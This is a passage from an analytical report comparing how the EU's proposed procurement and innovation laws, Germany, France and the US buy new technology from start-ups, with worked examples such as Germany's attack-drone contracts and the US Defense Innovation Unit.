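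The Commission expects the Act to cut administrative costs by €650 million a year, with €570 million of the savings going to firms and €80 million to public buyers. The total is about 0.025 percent of the €2.6 trillion or so that public bodies in the EU spend each year. The Commission also says the digital marketplace alone would save buyers €220 million, which is more than the €80 million it expects them to save from the whole Act. It may have calculated the two figures differently, or the Act's other duties may cost buyers much of what the marketplace saves them. The marketplace has no technical standard, delivery date or budget yet, according to The Next Web's *EU proposes a single procurement rulebook with a European preference*.

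### From a stated problem to a purchase

Suppose a hospital group loses €3 million a year to missed appointments. It could use the innovation procedure like this, with the stages taken from the proposal and the details invented:

1. **Problem.** The group describes the missed appointments and says how it will measure an improvement. It doesn't ask for any particular kind of software.
2. **Market consultation.** It talks to firms and learns that some would send better reminders, while others would predict who won't turn up and offer the slot to someone else.
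3. **Selection.** It chooses five firms, and can decide whether to test their finances and experience.
4. **Testing.** Each firm runs its product in one clinic for three months.
5. **Validation and assessment.** The group tries the best two products in other clinics, to check that the results didn't depend on one enthusiastic manager, and compares their costs.
6. **Purchase.** It buys directly from the successful firm, or from more than one, without a new competition.

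This is close to what a British buyer can already do under the competitive flexible procedure. A firm would know from the start that a good trial could lead to an order. Before the trial, the group would also have to involve whoever controls the main budget, which may put some buyers off.

As with the UK's direct award for prototypes, the condition that a solution must not yet be on the market could exclude a start-up that had already finished its software. The hospital could still buy the software through the open procedure, but the start-up would have to compete on price and quality.

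The performance condition could cause the same problem as in the innovation partnership. If the final Act lets buyers adjust their targets after testing, the procedure will suit AI much better than the partnership does. But unlimited adjustment would make it easier for a buyer to favour one firm, so negotiators have reason to be careful.

### Why research gets its own law

The Public Procurement Act would exclude all contracts that are only for research and development. The European Innovation Act, which the Commission proposed on the same day, would set common rules for them. The Commission argues that countries treat these contracts differently and buyers are unsure which law applies, so buyers from different countries seldom fund research together. A buyer that followed the new rules could also be confident in most cases that its payments weren't illegal state aid.

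According to *The European Innovation Act, tested*, a rule-by-rule analysis by law professor Thibault Schrepel (2026), 28 of the proposal's 41 articles form a code for buyers of research. Buyers would have to consult the market first, hire several firms in parallel, run the work in phases, give innovation a 15 percent weight in the award and leave intellectual property with the firms. They could depart from the phases and the ownership rule for good reasons, and would have to evaluate offers within two months, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the European Innovation Act*. The firm in the earlier example, which spends €250,000 a month, would still spend €500,000 during a two-month evaluation.

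A buyer would have to choose between the two Acts before it knew whether the product worked. The research rules cover only a small supply of the finished product, while the innovation procedure covers both research and larger purchases. A hospital that chose the research rules because it had money only for research would need a second competition if it later wanted to buy the product in quantity. The new research law could therefore lead to more successful trials without leading to more orders.

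The Commission wants to raise research's share of public procurement fivefold, to 3 percent. It assumes that private firms would match the extra money, which would lift total research spending in the EU from 2.2 to 3 percent of GDP. The Commission's Joint Research Centre estimates that the package would add up to €452 billion to GDP and 507,000 jobs over ten years.

Those benefits depend on buyers spending the money, and the Act wouldn't require them to. Schrepel found that the phrase "Member States shall" appears nowhere in it. It provides no fine for buyers that ignore the procedure and no supervisor to check whether they follow it. If total procurement stayed the same, governments would have to cut other purchases to find the extra €69 billion a year. A clearer law may persuade some hesitant buyers, but legal certainty seems unlikely to produce a fivefold increase. The Commission's own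 Regulatory Scrutiny Board also gave the impact assessment two negative opinions.

After those opinions, the Commission took the definition of "innovative startup" out of the proposal, and the term will appear in a separate recommendation instead. If that recommendation gets governments to count start-ups the same way, it could fill one of the gaps in the figures that made purchases from new firms hard to measure.

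### The ownership rule in Article 11

Article 11 would limit who can win research contracts. Buyers would have to open them to firms from EU countries and from countries whose agreements with the EU cover research. The countries with such agreements are currently those of the wider European Economic Area and the Western Balkans. At least half the research would also have to take place in an eligible country.

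The UK's procurement agreement with the EU doesn't cover research, so a British start-up would usually be shut out. A buyer could admit it only if too few eligible firms met the requirements or the cost became disproportionate.

Where security or public order justifies it, a buyer could go further and admit only EU firms that no third country controls. Schrepel points out that the Act doesn't define "control of a third country". Suppose American venture funds own 55 percent of a Paris start-up whose engineers and work are all in Paris. The start-up would be eligible if the phrase means control by a foreign government, but not if it means control by any foreign owner.

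European start-ups often need American money because there is too little at home, so a wide reading would affect some of the most promising ones. A firm that couldn't document its ownership chain would be excluded automatically, and documenting it is harder for a firm with four rounds of investors than for a family company. The Act has no review procedure for firms that think the buyer got it wrong. The EU's existing law on challenges covers only contracts under the 2014 directives, so these firms would have to rely on whatever their national courts offered.

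The Commission justifies the rule by arguing that research needs close work with the buyer and testing on site, and that public money should build up European industry. The first argument supports asking where the work takes place, but gives little reason to ask who owns the company. Ownership matters when a foreign owner could pass on secrets or withdraw the product. That risk is serious for a drone detector at an air base and much smaller for hospital reminders. The final law could reflect this difference by defining control and requiring the buyer to explain the threat.

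### Security and home demand against price and choice

The Public Procurement Act would set up a broader system of European preference. It separates "covered" firms and goods, which have access to EU contracts under an international agreement, from everyone else. Buyers could exclude bidders who aren't covered, require a minimum share of European or covered content, or give European and covered bids an advantage on price or score.

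For foreign bidders, the 2026 proposals would partly write existing case law into legislation. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the Turkish builder Kolin, that firms from countries without a procurement agreement with the EU have no right to equal treatment. The larger change would let the Commission make restrictions compulsory, for example if a country broke its promise to let European firms bid or if the EU depended too heavily on that country's supplies.

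Supporters of European preference can point to the US government order that cut off two Anthropic models in June, when no contract clause could have kept them running in Europe. *European preference* (2026), from the Catalan newspaper Ara, ties the proposal to the 2024 Draghi report, which urged the EU to depend less on the US and China. Supporters also argue that young European firms need customers at home before they can grow, as Uyarra did when she compared a first contract with a research grant.

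The buyer bears the cost of European preference. Suppose a hospital treats European bids as 20 percent cheaper than they are. A European bid of €1.2 million then counts as €960,000 and beats a Chinese bid of €1 million, so the hospital pays €200,000 more. That may be a fair price for a patient-records system that a foreign government can't switch off, but paying extra for office chairs would be a waste of money. Preference also removes bidders from a market in which many competitions already attract only one.

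China's commerce ministry says the proposal discriminates against foreign firms and has urged the EU to respect world trade rules, according to Xinhua's *China urges EU to revise discriminatory clauses in public procurement act proposal* (2026). China has not joined the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which weakens its claim to equal access. Some EU governments also want a looser preference. Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Calls for ‘Level Playing Field’, Harmonised Rules for European Industries* (2026) quotes Luxembourg's economy minister, Lex Delles, calling for "Made with Europe", which would include trading partners. Delles was speaking about the Industrial Accelerator Act, a separate proposal with its own preference rules.

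Both sides may overestimate how much the framework would affect American AI. The US and the UK belong to the procurement agreement, so many of their firms would count as covered and keep their access unless the Commission restricted it. The framework would restrict Chinese suppliers much more than the American developers whose models most European AI products run on.

A preference for European suppliers may not help start-ups much. A German start-up competing with a large German software company would gain nothing, because both are European. A rule requiring European content could even hurt the start-up if it pays to use an American AI model while its larger rival can afford to build one. Preference shifts contracts from foreign firms to European ones, and established European firms are better placed to win them.

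### Less room for national governments

The choice of a regulation rather than a directive is almost as contentious. In *A single European platform and less discretion for Member States*, Bonini (2026) calls it the main change, because it removes the freedom governments have when they write a directive into national law.

The Commission sees governments' freedom to add their own requirements, known as gold-plating, as part of the problem. A small firm that wants to sell in five countries has to learn five versions of the same directive. A prime contractor can pay lawyers in each country, so a single rulebook should help small firms more.

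The drawback of a regulation is that EU countries couldn't experiment with their own procurement rules. The UK wrote its flexible procedure after it left the EU, and other governments can now see how it works. Under a regulation, an EU government with a better idea would have to persuade the rest of the EU before it could try it. A bad rule would bind every country until the EU changed it, and the present directives have lasted twelve years.

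Public bodies can behave differently under the same law. Bristol and Leeds buy very differently under one British Act, and the gap between a Finnish city with specialist buyers and a village with none would remain under shared EU rules. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, notes that today's directives apply only above certain contract values. If that continues, national law will still govern many of the small contracts that start-ups begin with.

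### Why weapons buying stays national

The two September proposals would leave most defence buying unchanged. The Public Procurement Act would replace only the three civil directives. Defence buyers could choose whether to follow the Innovation Act's research rules, because the Commission considers military research too sensitive for a common procedure.

A separate set of laws is meant to simplify defence procurement and speed up permits. Negotiators for the governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal on it in June 2026 (European Pravda, *У ЄС зробили крок до спрощення процедур закупівель у сфері безпеки*, 2026), and the governments gave their final approval on 9 October (Council of the EU, *Simplification*, 2026). The amendments to the 2009 directive are themselves a directive (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*,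 2026), so each country has to put them into national law before its buyers change anything. The same directive simplifies the movement of defence products between EU countries, which should help a start-up that makes its sensors in one country and sells its detector in another.

The Commission has also proposed a €115 million programme for fast defence innovation. Soler and Schaefer (2026), in *Europe's defense startups are losing the rearmament race*, put German spending on military equipment at €85 billion last year, so the programme equals about twelve hours of that spending. The programme could pay for 230 trials at €500,000 each, but not for the orders that should follow.

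Those orders come from national budgets, and the EU treaties leave national security to each government. Ministers also have reasons to keep control, since they answer to voters for jobs in arms factories and want suppliers they can rely on in a war. Soler and Schaefer conclude that meaningful reform is up to national governments. Pedro Petiz of Tekever, a Portuguese drone maker, told them that the traditional process "is a nightmare" because it suits companies with long production cycles. He also accepted that a faster process still has to be fair, and the EU has mostly left ministries to decide how fair.

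### When the rules could apply

Ministers debated the Public Procurement Act in Brussels on 3 December 2026 (Council of the EU, *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)*, 2026). EU governments and the European Parliament now have to agree on a text. The defence package took nearly sixteen months from proposal to final approval. At that pace the Act would pass around the start of 2028, close to Jones Day's estimate of late 2027 at the earliest.

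If the EU published the regulation on 1 December 2027, it would enter into force 20 days later and apply from 21 December 2029. Governments need some of that time to connect their procurement platforms, but the current directives already allow buyers to try a friendlier approach.

The two September proposals also need to take effect together. If the Public Procurement Act applied first, the research contracts that the 2014 directive now covers would have no EU procedure until the Innovation Act also applied. European preference is the part most likely to delay agreement, and Jones Day considers its final wording and timetable uncertain.

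## How do Germany and France buy new defence technology, compared with the UK?

EU countries control most of their own weapons buying, so Germany and France do it differently. In Germany, members of parliament vote on every large defence contract. In France, parliament votes on the budget and leaves the contracts to the defence ministry, as in the UK.

### Germany's procurement office

BAAINBw, a Koblenz-based agency with about 13,000 staff, buys equipment for the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces. In 2023 an expert group led by Wambach told the economics ministry that Germany's procurement rules were badly suited to fast-changing technology. According to Bruegel's summary of their report, the group wanted the Bundeswehr to adapt civilian products and improve them while using them, instead of running long, risk-averse programmes.

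Germany's federal auditors reported in 2025 that, sixteen years after the navy commissioned its first K130 corvette, it still could not fly drones from any of the five in use, although it considered this essential. The case shows how long an agreed need can go unmet, but not that officials distrust start-ups, because fitting drones to a warship also means changing the ship.

Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, presented a reform of the country's defence procurement agency in May 2026. According to Großwald's *Germany's Defence Procurement* (2026), the agency will sort purchases into a fast track for urgent or off-the-shelf products, a track for new technology and a track for major programmes. These resemble the three segments the UK introduced in April, but the UK has published target times for signing contracts, while Germany had published no milestones by early November.

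### The €25 million vote

The Bundestag's budget committee must approve any defence contract worth more than €25 million. The threshold still applies, despite several attempts to change it, and the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 31. Sitzung* (2026), a defence committee agenda from July, lists contracts submitted under it. Table.Media's *25 million euro threshold* (2025) reported that the head of the procurement agency had reopened the debate about the threshold in August 2025. In September 2026 Thomas Röwekamp, who chairs the defence committee, proposed replacing the vote with a parliamentary body to oversee defence planning.

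The committee received 103 of these contracts in 2025, worth more than €83.5 billion, an average of over €800 million each. By 4 November 2026 it had decided on 68 more. The air-base detector in the earlier example would cost far too little to need a vote, but one order for a start-up's successful product can reach €25 million.

A vote doesn't always cause a long delay. On 14 October 2026 the committee approved a framework worth more than €1.1 billion for drones that catch other drones in nets, and the agency signed it the next day. Trade reports name the supplier as ARGUS Interception, a young German company. The vote also lets the committee catch bad deals. In April it paused a €263 million order for tank containers because the price of each had risen 105 percent.

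### The acceleration law

The *Gesetz zur beschleunigten Planung und Beschaffung für die Bundeswehr* (2026), published in the federal law gazette, took effect on 14 February 2026 and expires at the end of 2035. It left the €25 million vote in place and changed how the agency runs a purchase:

| Subject | What the law allows | Likely effect on start-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty exemption | Buyers can presume that purchases for European or NATO readiness affect essential security interests | Faster awards, but fewer open competitions |
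| Advance payment | Buyers can pay early if they expect this to bring more bidders, better quality or faster growth in capacity | Less cash needed |
| Lots | Buyers need not divide large contracts | Harder to bid alone |
| Compatibility | Buyers can skip a competition when only equipment that another EU country has ordered would let their forces work together | Favours products already in use |
| Funding | Buyers can open a competition before they have secured the money, if they say so | Earlier start, but a risk of wasted bids |
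| Innovation partnership | Defence buyers can use this civil procedure, which joins development and purchase | A trial can lead straight to an order |

The rule on lots is the clearest loss for small firms, because the duty to divide contracts exists to protect small and medium-sized companies, according to the law firm Noerr. The rule on advance payment could help them most. A German buyer can now more easily pay part of the price up front, whereas a British start-up that spends six months installing a detector may have to finance all the work itself.

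Some of the friendlier provisions are weak. When nothing suitable is on the market, buyers "should" consider describing the result they want instead of the product. They don't have to record that they considered it, so it will be hard to tell whether they did.

The law also makes it harder for legal challenges to delay or overturn contracts. If the public procurement tribunal rejects a losing bidder's challenge, an appeal no longer stops the agency from signing. Where the agency has broken certain rules, the tribunal can let the contract stand and instead impose a fine of up to 10 percent of the contract's value. An incumbent therefore has less chance to keep earning while it sues, but a start-up treated unfairly also has less chance of getting the award overturned.

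Buyers may restrict a competition to EU-based bidders at any stage. Firms from countries whose trade agreements cover the contract count as EU bidders, but the main international agreement on procurement leaves out most weapons. A British drone maker could therefore be excluded halfway through a competition.

### The innovation centre at Erding

Pistorius opened the Bundeswehr's innovation centre in Erding, Bavaria, on 2 February 2026. According to Zinn's *3d printing, drones and supersonic tech for the Bundeswehr* (2026), the centre is meant to turn ideas from troops, researchers and start-ups into usable equipment quickly. The news agency dpa reported in *Pistorius opens Bundeswehr innovation centre* (2026) that he presented it as a first step away from traditional procurement.

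The centre joins several existing innovation bodies. A Bundestag (2026) paper lists a cybersecurity agency, the innovation agency SPRIND, separate hubs for digital technology, space and drones, and a laboratory for soldiers' equipment. A founder with a drone detector could reasonably approach four of them. The UK had a similar overlap and merged its defence innovation bodies. Table.Media's *Procurement* (2026) reported that the centre's opening also drew private criticism of how it is organised.

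Erding is most likely to help if it can pass successful products to a programme with money to buy them. Otherwise, like the UK's innovation units, it could run trials that don't lead to purchases.

### How Germany bought its attack drones

The Bundeswehr's largest purchase from start-ups so far is loitering munitions, armed drones that circle over an area before diving at a target, from the German firms Helsing and Stark Defence. The contracts show that a German buyer can move quickly and take a risk on new firms, though parliament limited the spending.

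In October 2025 the Bundeswehr compared drones at its Munster training area. Helsing's HX-2 hit the target in all 17 launches, Stark's Virtus missed on both attempts, and Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms company, had no working demonstrator. The Jerusalem Post reported that the Virtus also missed twice at a British Army exercise in Kenya, and that a battery caught fire in each country.

These samples are small. A drone with a true hit rate of 84 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of hitting 17 times in a row, and one with a true hit rate of 53 percent would have about the same chance of missing four times in a row. The trials were good evidence that the HX-2 was better on those days, but weak evidence of how either drone would perform in a war.

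The Bundeswehr later said that all the manufacturers scored direct hits in further tests. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, reported that officials put the hit rate at 90 percent and considered that good enough to start buying.

The defence ministry wanted frameworks worth up to €1.46 billion for Helsing and €2.86 billion for Stark, even though Stark had done worse in its trial. On 25 February 2026 the budget committee approved first contracts of about €269 million each but capped each framework at €1 billion, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026). Spending above the cap needs a new vote. Committee members said they wanted to avoid committing billions over many years without parliamentary control.

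The other objection was that Peter Thiel, the American investor who co-founded Palantir, holds a stake in Stark. The Greens demanded more information about the company's ownership and suggested that Stark replace him. The ministry told members of parliament in a confidential report that his stake was passive, and Stark said that he owned less than 10 percent and had no special voting rights. Table.Media's *Combat drone procurement* (2026) reported that the governing conservatives were less worried about the stake than the ministry was. The committee's conditions didn't mention Thiel.

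DroneXL reports that the first contracts cover several thousand drones from each company, but doesn't give exact numbers. If a contract covered 3,000 drones and nothing else, each would cost about €90,000, and even an order for 300 would require a vote.

Under another of parliament's conditions, the agency can order these drones in quantity only after they pass qualification, the tests that clear them for use by troops. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) reports that firm orders had so far covered only the drones needed for those tests. The Virtus passed its live-warhead tests in late August 2026, and *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026), from the German defence news site hartpunkt, reports that the HX-2 finished its own in mid-November. Höller's *German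 attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (2026) reports that the procurement agency planned first deliveries and troop training before the end of the year.

Parliament approved the purchase four months after the comparative trial, and deliveries came more than a year after it. A start-up with 12 months of cash would have run out of money by then. Helsing could afford to wait, and it raised $1.8 billion from investors in July 2026 alone.

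The HX-2 has a weaker record in Ukraine than in trials. According to a Politico report cited by The Jerusalem Post, Helsing's drones hit their target in five of 14 attempts, or 36 percent. Helsing denied similar reports and told the broadcaster DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment. In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a reporter watched one fail to launch at first and then abandon its mission in cloudy weather. The crew hit a truck on its next mission. A sergeant in the unit said that an earlier Helsing drone also started badly but hit more than half its targets after the company responded to feedback.

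The Bundeswehr seems to have allowed for this. It expects at least 25 percent of the drones to hit in combat, according to hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026). If a drone costs about €90,000, each hit at that rate would cost about €360,000, which could be worthwhile against a tank but not against a truck.

Rheinmetall signed its own framework soon afterwards, in the spring of 2026, with a first order of €300 million and a ceiling of €1 billion. That first order is larger than either start-up's, although Rheinmetall had nothing working to show in October. The agency now has three suppliers and can shift its orders towards whichever drone performs best, but the start-ups have not won a larger share for being better prepared.

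Other young German firms have won orders too. Bruegel records a significant drone order in 2025 for Quantum Systems, a Munich company best known for reconnaissance drones. In October 2026 the agency ordered six counter-drone systems from TYTAN Technologies, also of Munich, and did not publish the price.

Even so, start-ups' share of German arms buying appears to have fallen. A Kiel Institute study cited by Soler and Schaefer found that Germany bought 21 percent of its arms from innovative suppliers before the war in Ukraine and 9 percent in 2025. If the 21 percent applies to 2020, Bruegel's order totals imply that these suppliers won about €6.6 billion that year and €6.8 billion in 2025, so nearly all the growth in orders went to other firms. Emil Archambault of the German Council on Foreign Relations told Soler and Schaefer that the figure can mislead, because Germany is replacing tanks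 and aircraft that start-ups don't make. The 2025 share also predates the attack-drone contracts.

### France's procurement directorate

France's procurement directorate, the DGA, has more power over its programmes than the German agency does. It reports to the armed forces minister, employs its own engineers, runs its own test sites and oversees the defence industry as well as buying from it. Parliament passes a multi-year spending law and votes on the budget each year, but doesn't approve individual contracts.

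Since 2018 the directorate has had a Defence Innovation Agency, which funds research and trials and looks for civilian technology with military uses. France's spending law for 2024 to 2030 sets aside €10 billion of its roughly €413 billion, or 2.4 percent, for innovation. That money is more secure than a yearly trial budget, but much of it goes to research by large companies and laboratories.

French buyers can also purchase an innovative defence product without a competition if the contract is worth less than €300,000 before VAT. The ceiling was €100,000 until the end of 2024. The new ceiling is slightly below the value of the £300,000 trial in the air-base example. A start-up still needs a competition, or another legal ground for buying without one, to win a larger order, so the rule makes trials easier but does not fund later orders.

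The ministry has had plans to help small firms sell to it since 2012, and its more recent one also covers start-ups and mid-sized companies. It says the share reaching small and mid-sized firms rose from 14 to 25 percent between 2022 and 2024. That looks far better than in the UK, where the Ministry of Defence's direct spending with small firms has stayed at about 4 percent of its spending with industry.

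The two figures probably don't measure the same thing. The French statistical category for mid-sized firms includes companies with nearly 5,000 employees, which are far too large to count as SMEs by British or EU standards. It also matters whether the ministry counts payments or new orders. If small and mid-sized firms won €2.8 billion of €20 billion in orders one year, and €3 billion of €12 billion two years later because the ministry had bought fewer aircraft, their share would rise from 14 to 25 percent even though they had gained only €200 million. Without the totals behind the percentages, the claim is weak evidence that start-ups are selling more.

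### Preligens and Harmattan AI

Preligens, a Paris company founded in 2016, makes AI software that finds aircraft, ships and vehicles in satellite images. A ministry-backed fund invested in it in 2020, and in 2022 the procurement directorate awarded it a framework agreement worth up to €240 million over seven years. Few European start-ups had won a comparable deal from a defence ministry at the time.

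Two years later Safran, a large French aerospace company, bought Preligens for about €220 million. That was less than the ceiling of one of Preligens's contracts, which suggests that investors didn't expect the ministry to order anything close to the full amount. Stark's and Helsing's €1 billion ceilings may also be much higher than their actual orders. After the sale, the ministry was buying the same software from a large firm instead of a small one.

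Harmattan AI, founded in 2024, moved faster. In 2025 it won an order for about 1,000 small drones in time for a major French military exercise the following year. Dassault Aviation, which makes the Rafale fighter, led a $200 million investment in the company in January 2026. The exercise set a delivery date for the order and provided soldiers who needed the drones, much as the German brigade in Lithuania did for the attack drones.

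Both French start-ups ended up close to an established manufacturer. That can help a young company produce in volume and sell abroad, but the ministry may eventually have fewer independent suppliers to choose from.

### What comes from law and what from practice

| | UK | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Defence ministry | Procurement agency, then parliament for large contracts | Procurement directorate and minister |
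| Approval threshold | No vote in Parliament; Cabinet Office approval for some direct awards above £20m | Budget committee vote above €25m | No vote on individual contracts |
| Fast route | Three-month target for drones, software and AI | Fast-track and innovation lanes; acceleration law | No competition for innovative purchases below €300,000 |
| Earmarked money | £400m a year for UK Defence Innovation; target of 10% of equipment spending for new technology | Spread across several innovation bodies | €10bn for innovation, 2024–2030 |
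| Home preference | Security exemption, no general preference for British firms | Buyers may limit bidding to the EU | Non-European bidders admitted to defence contracts if the buyer agrees |
| Start-up orders | £17m to Anduril in 2023; places on the Army's £900m AI framework | €269m each approved for Helsing and Stark | Up to €240m for Preligens; about 1,000 drones from Harmattan AI |

The approval thresholds, the French ceiling and the German rules on lots, advance payment and EU bidders are formal rules, which officials can't change. The British three-month target and the German lanes are management decisions, which a minister could drop without a vote.

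The start-up orders result much more from buying practice than from procurement law. Germany's new law took effect only 11 days before the vote on the attack drones, after the ministry had run the trials and drawn up the contracts. France signed its Preligens framework under the same 2009 EU directive that German buyers were using at the time. British buyers have comparable freedoms, such as awarding prototype contracts directly and running a single competition that covers both trial and order.

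Unlike many British trials, the German attack drone trial also came with a plan to buy and use the equipment. The ministry was due to equip a brigade in Lithuania with the drones from 2027, and it asked parliament for the money within months of the trial. The threat from Russia made the purchase easier to justify, but the ministry could have done the same under the old law.

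## What happened where buying was opened to new firms?

Germany's attack drones and France's Preligens framework are single purchases, so they can't show how much a country gains by changing the way it buys. The best evidence comes from the US Air Force, which in 2018 began running two kinds of research competition side by side. In one it named the technology it wanted, and in the other it let firms propose anything.

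### The Air Force's open competitions

Both kinds belong to Small Business Innovation Research, a programme that Congress created in 1982 to pay small firms for research and development. A small first award pays a firm to find out whether its idea is feasible, and a larger second award pays for a prototype. The armed forces can't use the result until they buy it under a separate contract, so the programme has the same gap between trial and order as its British counterparts.

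In one specified competition, the Air Force sought a conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. The open competitions, which started in May 2018, did not specify a technology. A firm had to find a part of the Air Force that might buy its product and report on whether the product would work there. The first award was about $50,000 for three months, compared with $150,000 for nine months in the specified competitions.

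Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, measured how winning an Air Force award affected a firm by comparing narrow winners with narrow losers. Evaluators scored each proposal separately on its technology, team and commercial potential, and the Air Force made awards down the list until the money ran out. If there was money for 40 awards, the firm in 40th place might have 71 points and the firm in 41st place 70, so the two would be about equally good. If firms just above the line do better over many competitions than firms just below it, the award is probably the reason. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. Comparing all winners with all losers would have been misleading, since better firms win more often and would probably have sold more anyway.

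The method fails if evaluators can raise a favoured firm's score above the winning cutoff. The researchers found no cluster of firms just above the cutoff, and no jump there in 11 characteristics that the firms already had when they applied. In addition, 81 percent of applicants had at least one partial score that didn't match their result, such as a loser that beat a winner on technology. A single evaluator would therefore have struggled to manipulate the outcome.

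The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme. The researchers followed them until January 2023, at least three years after the award. The table gives the effect of winning on a firm's chance of each outcome, in percentage points:

| Later outcome | Open competition | Specified competition |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the programme | +11.4 | −8.6, not statistically significant |
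| Venture capital | +12 | No effect |
| Patent | +8.9 | Lower, weakly significant |
| Unusually original patent | +7 | No effect |
| Further awards from the programme | No effect | Higher, weakly significant |

About one in six firms in the sample later won a military contract outside the programme, so 11.4 points is a large gain from a $50,000 award. But the estimate is imprecise, and the true gain could be much smaller. The measure also counts a $20,000 order the same as a $20 million one, although the researchers found a similar pattern when they used dollar amounts. The order need not be for the technology that the award paid for. Anduril, the most successful example, won its first US government contract in an open competition in 2019 and had at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023.

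At least part of the gain from open competitions came from letting firms say what they could offer, not just from attracting better firms. Applicants to open competitions were more likely to have venture capital already, at 9.7 percent against 2.3 percent for specified competitions. But the results barely changed when the researchers adjusted for firms' age, size and technology, and older firms, not younger ones, gained the military contracts. Among 507 firms that had applied to a specified competition before an open one, winning the open one raised the chance of a military contract by 15.1 percentage points. Within the specified competitions, winners of the more loosely worded ones went on to patent more.

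Differences in officials' attitudes to risk can't explain the gap, because both kinds of competition used the same scoring, sometimes done by the same people. In the open competitions, officials didn't need to know in advance what to ask for. They also risked only $50,000 each time, which made a bad choice easier to accept.

One of the study's four researchers worked for the Air Force and another was an unpaid government employee for the research, although the method leaves them little room to bias the results in the programme's favour. The researchers found no effect from winning the larger second award, which averages about $830,000, but they suggest that the prospect of it may partly explain why firms and investors value the first.

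A European ministry could copy the open format cheaply. Britain already has a similar scheme in DASA's open call, according to Howell and colleagues, but DASA has published too little data to show whether it worked as well. It would be much harder to match the size of the American military as a customer. About half of the winners' later military contracts came from services other than the Air Force. An investor who sees a $50,000 award can hope for sales to the whole American military, whereas a similar award from a small country might lead to a long wait and sales to only one air base. European ministries could narrow that difference by accepting each other's trial results.

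The format should suit products with civilian uses best. The effect on military contracts was 16.4 points among firms outside the aerospace and defence industry, compared with 9.4 points among all firms in the same analysis. A start-up that already sells its drone detector to airports therefore looks like a better candidate than one developing a new torpedo.

### Frameworks with several suppliers

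The other American evidence is weaker because nobody has compared firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. US buyers also use framework agreements, which can have one supplier or several. Since 2008 the rules have favoured several, and buyers have needed written approval from the head of their agency to give one company a framework worth more than $100 million. Since 2020 defence buyers have also been able to choose a framework's suppliers without considering price until they place an order.

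Bruegel compared small firms' sales to the defence department after they first joined a framework with those of small firms on other types of contract. Firms on frameworks with several suppliers sold 456 percent more, or about 5.6 times as much, while firms that were the only supplier on theirs sold 168 percent more, or about 2.7 times as much. The uncertainty ranges, 298 to 678 percent and 116 to 233 percent, don't overlap, so the difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

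Bruegel warns that the figures describe trends, not causal effects. Buyers choose which firms to admit, and firms choose when to apply. A company that has just hired 50 engineers and a bid team is more likely to get a place, and its sales would probably have grown anyway. Frameworks with several suppliers may also be more common for products that the armed forces were already buying more of, such as software. A researcher could separate these effects from the framework's own by following the firms that narrowly missed a place, as the Air Force study did.

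Small firms' share of all US defence procurement rose from 17 to 20 percent after a 2013 reform encouraged frameworks with several suppliers, but other policies changed around the same time. Congress began raising the research money reserved for small firms in 2011, and the defence department opened a new innovation unit in 2015. American buyers may also reserve individual orders for small firms, so some of the gain may come from these reservations rather than from having several suppliers.

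The approval rule would be easy to copy in Europe, and it requires an official who wants a single supplier to explain why. But it works better in a large market. If each drone maker needs €3 million to set up production, a second supplier adds 1.5 percent to the cost of a €200 million order and 15 percent to a €20 million one. For software already written, the extra cost can be close to nothing, so even a small country could afford several suppliers of AI tools.

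### The Defense Innovation Unit

The Defense Innovation Unit, based in Silicon Valley, opened in 2015. It publishes a problem and asks firms how they would solve it. Firms usually have about ten days to reply in at most five pages or 15 slides. The unit invites the best firms to pitch, asks some of them for a full proposal, and negotiates an agreement for a prototype. If the unit chose the firm in a competition and the prototype works, the US defence department can order it in quantity without a second competition. A British direct award for a prototype doesn't allow this kind of follow-on order.

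Firms have responded in large numbers to the Defense Innovation Unit's calls for proposals. The unit received 1,016 proposals in 2020 and, according to its own report, 1,768 in response to 33 calls in the 2023 fiscal year. The following year it received 2,436 for 27 calls and signed 81 prototype contracts worth $403.8 million, as its then director told Congress (Beck (2024), in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*). Of the 411 companies it had funded by then, 68 percent were small and 32 percent had never sold to the defence department.

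Only about 3 percent of those proposals led to a contract, but short proposals limit how much firms spend on losing bids. If a proposal costs $3,000 in staff time, a firm spends about $90,000 on average for each contract it wins, and the average contract is worth $5 million. Martin, the MP who criticised British procurement, described firms that spent about $90,000 over several years and won nothing.

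GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, found that 85 percent of the unit's prototype awards had missed its 90-day target, taking about 172 days on average. The unit kept the target but now treats it as an ideal.

From 2016 to 2023 the unit signed 450 prototype agreements, and 62 of them, or 14 percent, led to production. The unit prefers to count projects, and 51 percent of those with at least one finished prototype led to production. The rates differ because the unit often pays several firms to work on the same problem and because many prototypes were still in progress. In one project, two firms finished building small underwater vehicles for the Navy in 2019, and one of them got a production contract in 2023. The project counts as a success when the unit counts projects, but only one of its two agreements counts as a success when it counts agreements. Neither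 rate reflects the four years between the finished prototype and the contract.

Few products reach production each year. Defense Daily reports that the number fell from 17 in fiscal 2022 to 10 in 2023, and Beck put it at 13 for 2024. In 2023 the unit concluded that its work had had limited effect, partly because the department struggles to buy new technology in large quantities. The unit made scaling up its main aim and received over $983 million for 2024, more than five times the previous year's funding. GAO found that the unit had still not set measurable goals for this aim by September 2024, so it couldn't tell whether it was succeeding.

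European buyers could copy the unit's practice of having other parts of the military fund its prototypes, which provided more than 90 percent of the money. A programme that has paid for a prototype has already found a budget and has some reason to want the result, which probably helps explain why about half of the projects lead to production. In five of the six projects that GAO examined, the documents identified a possible route to an order before anyone signed a prototype agreement. European programmes would need some uncommitted money to do this, but not a budget the size of America's.

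### Drone contests with orders attached

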